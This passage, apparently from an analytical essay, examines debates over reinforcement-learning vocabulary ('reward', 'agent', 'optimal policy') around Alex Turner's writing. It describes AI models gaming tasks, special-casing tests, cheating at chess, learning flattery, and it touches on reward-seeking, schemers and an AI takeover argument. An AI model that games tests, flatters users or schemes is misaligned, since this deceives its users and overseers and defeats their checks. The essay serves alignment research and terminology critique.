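| Discount rate | A multiplier that gives later rewards less weight in training | A system that discounts the future in its own plans |
| Objective | The loss function that training reduces | Something that controls the trained system's choices |

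The discount rate changes only the size of the training updates, but people can easily mistake it for a measure of how much the trained system will care about the future. With a rate of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for only about a third as much as an immediate one. A system trained this way might still learn to plan much further ahead, and one trained without discounting might never plan at all.

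The list also includes "training", "learning", "attention", "hallucination" and "reasoning" models. Most of these are hard to avoid when discussing the field, and Turner acknowledged that some are useful and some are necessary for communication. His advice was mainly about private thought. He suggested thinking "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations" instead of "optimal", on the theory that a long phrase becomes a single idea with practice.

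Turner had given similar advice about "policy" in 2023, when he told readers to switch without waiting for everyone else. He had made the switch himself about a month earlier, and reported benefits and no trouble communicating. This makes the proposal easy to try, but one person's impression after a month is weak evidence that it works.

### Do serious arguments depend on the words?

Turner posted the 2024 essay on a discussion forum and added that "subtle word games" account for much of the argument about the risk of AI accidents. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed that many terms are suggestive and thought most of the relevant people did too. He rejected Turner's stronger claim, pointing out that evidence of misleading vocabulary is only weak evidence that the arguments depend on it.

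Turner and Greenblatt disagreed about whether replacing the word "reward" would weaken Ajeya Cotra's argument about an AI takeover. Turner thought she relied heavily on the word, and that without it, it would be harder to justify singling out particular guesses about a system's long-term goals. Greenblatt answered that her argument would hold up just as well if she wrote "thing that resulted in reinforcement" instead.

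With that substitution, Cotra claims that a system trained on many tasks may come to pursue whatever resulted in reinforcement. The reasons for the claim, such as graders' mistakes, are the same as before, so Greenblatt is right that it isn't a word game. But "whatever resulted in reinforcement" could mean the recorded number, the reviewers' approval or a finished task, and these lead to different predictions. The longer phrase makes a reader ask which one Cotra means, which supports Turner's more modest point.

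Greenblatt also thought the terms do little harm to people who have done enough technical work to separate them from their everyday meanings. Another commenter gave "expectation" as an example. He uses it to mean a weighted average, and he didn't want to keep proving that he knew this differed from the everyday meaning. People who work with probability understand "the expected value of a fair die is 3.5" as a statement about an average.

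The word "reward" is harder to separate from its everyday meaning, because predictions based on that meaning rarely fail during training. A policy that earns high reward then behaves much as if it wanted reward, as the red-goal example showed. Turner believed throughout a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory that this kind of training tends to create agents, so technical work does not reliably correct such misunderstandings.

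One researcher in the discussion had met many people who confidently predicted disaster based on word games, but most of them were junior. He blamed recruitment, in which junior people with little time explain the arguments to even more junior people. If he is right, careful wording matters most in introductory material. Turner's complaint about Yoshua Bengio suggests that the problem isn't confined to beginners, if Turner understood Bengio correctly.

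### The cost of changing words and of keeping them

The commenter who defended "expectation" wanted people to criticize arguments instead of vocabulary. If a word has led someone to a wrong conclusion, a critic can unpack the word and show where the reasoning fails. Until then, he thought, it is better to assume the speaker isn't confused. Turner replied that repeated experience, not just seeing words he disliked, had led him to conclude that people were confused.

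A reader of the 2023 post called it a judgement call whether people should avoid "agent" wherever its associations don't fit, or keep the word and constantly remind each other that these agents may not plan. He preferred to keep it because he thought changing standard terminology would be very burdensome. He also thought it perfectly normal to say that a reinforcement learning agent is often better understood as a bundle of reactions to situations. Turner answered that each reader can switch alone, which avoids both problems. Switching alone does remove the need to coordinate, but the reader still has to translate everyone else's papers.

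Translation takes effort. One participant described listening for loose terms and keeping track of both what he would have meant by them and his best guess at what the speaker meant. He basically couldn't do this when he was tired. Another participant thought that Turner's long phrases would use up the working memory people need for new ideas.

The participant who tracked two interpretations recommended asking for a concrete example. If someone claims that unbounded optimization leads to a takeover, the example might be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. A sceptic can then ask why anyone expects an AI to want things in that way. This exposes a hidden assumption about as well as a replacement word would, without new vocabulary. Turner uses the trash robot and its button for the same purpose in his essay.

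Another objection is that precise substitutes can hide ignorance. The phrase "trained by reinforcement learning" is clear, but it doesn't capture what people were trying to describe with "agent". G0034 avoids this problem because nobody could mistake it for an explanation.

### What the replacement words suggest

Turner's replacements also mislead. "Equilibrated under policy update operations" doesn't mean the same as "optimal". In the two-action example, suppose action A gives a reward of 1, B gives 3, and the policy chooses A with probability 0.9999. With a learning rate of 0.5, the average update changes A's score by about 0.0001 per step. The policy has almost stopped changing, but it earns about 1, while the optimal policy earns 3.

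One reader suggested "converged" for a policy that has stopped changing. Turner disliked the word because it seemed to imply that the optimal policy was inevitable. Another reader pointed out that in mathematics, convergence only means approaching some limit, which doesn't have to be unique or optimal. Turner agreed. He had read an unwanted suggestion into a technical term, much as he thinks other people do with "reward".

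His other substitute for "optimal policy", "reinforcement-maximizing policy", matches the definition but sounds odd to anyone who associates reinforcement with updates. A policy that always earns the highest possible reward gets no further updates once the baseline has caught up, so in the ordinary sense of the word it is getting no reinforcement. The word is also associated with behaviourism, which could lead readers to think of training as stimulus and response and to underestimate how much a network might compute in between.

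In everyday use, "policy" also means a rule that people adopted on purpose and can state, such as a company's refund policy. A network's policy may contain no rule that anyone could write down, and a report that a chatbot has "a policy of flattering users" would sound like an accusation.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner wrote that reward chisels cognition into a network. The metaphor vividly separates the effect of reward from the desire for it, but it also suggests a sculptor who works from a plan and makes permanent cuts. Turner himself thinks designers don't know in detail what their rewards will produce, and later updates can undo earlier ones.

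In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer recommended thinking of training as selection rather than incentive. He reported that this led him to drop an unconscious assumption that models are strongly goal-directed by default, and to see goal-directedness as something training may or may not produce. His report is some evidence that new words can change conclusions, but the same shift led him to dismiss reward-seeking too confidently.

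### What happened to the essay's title

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is a useful test, because he chose its words carefully and many readers still misunderstood it. People took language models' "reward hacking" as evidence against it.

Turner had dealt with this misunderstanding before. After OpenAI published a paper on cheating by its reasoning models, he commented that the results did "kinda" show a model optimizing for reward, but not in his sense. The model was trying to pass the tests, and it didn't state that it wanted to pass them to get a high reward signal.

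Turner also objected to the OpenAI paper's analogy to Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid citizens for rat tails and people began to farm rats. He pointed out that those people already wanted money, whereas a model doesn't start out wanting reward. The analogy still works as a warning about badly chosen measures.

Turner had explained the distinction, but he later came close to conceding that the essay was partly wrong. He accepted some responsibility as the author, but blamed the word "reward". He argued that if people had simply said that models game specifications a lot, few would have thought this contradicted him.

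He is probably right that readers connected the essay with reward hacking because both use the word "reward". But if everyone had adopted his preferred term, the essay would have been called "Reinforcement is not the optimization target", people would have called the cheating "reinforcement hacking", and readers would have seen the same contradiction. So the pleasant associations of "reward", his original complaint, don't explain this misreading. It happened because one word stood for both the signal itself and whatever scores well, and any other word used for both would have caused the same problem.

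The title made this worse. In the essay, Turner wrote that trained systems would not "intrinsically and primarily" value their reward signal. The title leaves out both adverbs and the word "signal", and it doesn't indicate whether the target belongs to the training algorithm or the trained system. A duller title, such as "Trained systems need not value their reward signal", would have prevented much of the confusion while keeping the word "reward".

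The September 2023 note that narrowed the essay's scope also didn't reach everyone. One reviewer later cited the essay to argue that it is technically incorrect to talk as if reward were the optimization target. After Gwern Branwen objected, the reviewer said instead that reward sometimes is the target and sometimes isn't. The essay's history is therefore better evidence against slogans than against the word "reward", although the word plainly confused Turner too.

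### How researchers use the words now

A forum post called *Confusion around the term reward hacking* sorts recent definitions of the term by which score the model exploits. In what it calls misspecified-reward exploitation, training strengthens behaviour that earns high training reward but that developers didn't want, such as flattery. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described to it. In one case, a user asked for a haiku and said its score would depend partly on the number of nature words, and the model wrote little except "tree", "river", "mountain" and "leaf".

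This division differs from the older one between gaming and tampering. Either kind of behavior can occur without the other. A model can become flattering without cheating on a stated task, and it can learn to cheat from training data with perfect labels. Calling both "reward hacking" encourages people to assume that a faulty training reward caused any cheating they see. The post cites a paper that explains reward hacking with examples from training but demonstrates it with models that cheat at chess, without examining how those models were trained.

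The post lists about five sources for each meaning. It also describes "specification gaming" as ambiguous in the same way, since the specification could be the training reward or the user's request. Turner's preferred label would therefore not have made clear what people meant. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for exploitation of the training reward and using "task gaming" for the rest.

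The table shows how several research groups have used the disputed words.

| Source | Wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper on cheating | "frontier reasoning model" and "the agent" | The same kind of system, within one paragraph |
| METR | "reward hacking" | Cheating on METR's own evaluation tasks |
| *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* | "reward hacker" | A model that special-cases tests after fine-tuning that used no reward |
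| EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* | "reward hacking in reinforcement learners" | Models that learn to exploit coding problems |
| Redwood Research | "reward-seeking" | Pursuing reward as a final goal, so schemers don't count |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI's study of o3 | "reward-seeking" | Pursuing a high score as an end or as a means |

Turner mentored the project that called its model a reward hacker. In his December 2025 post, he uses "reward signal" and "reward function" throughout, uses "cognition-updater" only when quoting the 2022 essay, and at one point mentions "a trained agent". Even if he has switched vocabulary in private, he still uses the standard terms when writing for other people.

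The last two rows show that "reward-seeking" has the same problem as "reward hacking", although it looks more precise. We can't tell from the growth in reward-seeking during o3's training whether Redwood's advice about reward-seekers would apply to o3, because the measurement would also count a schemer as reward-seeking.

"Agent" may be losing its older technical sense without anyone campaigning for the change. In the forum post, two of the quoted definitions about training rewards refer to an "agent", while those about cheating on stated tasks refer to "models" or "AI systems". The sample is small and hand-picked, but it suggests that people who write about chatbots have settled on "model" rather than "policy", and that "agent" increasingly means a model with tools.

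### Has anyone measured the effect?

The closest experiments concern trust in products. Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI systems, some written in humanlike terms and some not (*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, 2024). Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the systems described in humanlike terms. Trust seemed to depend more on the type of product combined with the kind of humanlike language.

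*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites this study and another that also found no overall effect. The 2026 paper tests descriptions of different technologies separately and measures a wider range of perceptions than trust alone.

These results should make us cautious about assuming that a humanlike word automatically changes what people believe. They are weak evidence about Turner's claim, though, because someone can distrust a product and still infer that it wants reward. No study appears to have tested whether the word "reward" or "agent" changes what readers predict a trained system will do.

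Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe the training of several systems to randomly chosen groups, using "reward" for one group, "reinforcement" for another and "G0034" for a third, and ask what each system will do in a new situation. The test should include systems whose behaviour is already known. The simulated mouse ran to the corner instead of the cheese, so readers who assume that systems pursue reward would get it wrong. The recurrent network switched levers when the payout moved, so readers who assume that systems never track reward would get that one wrong. If the new words only moved readers from the first mistake to the second, they would not have improved their reasoning.
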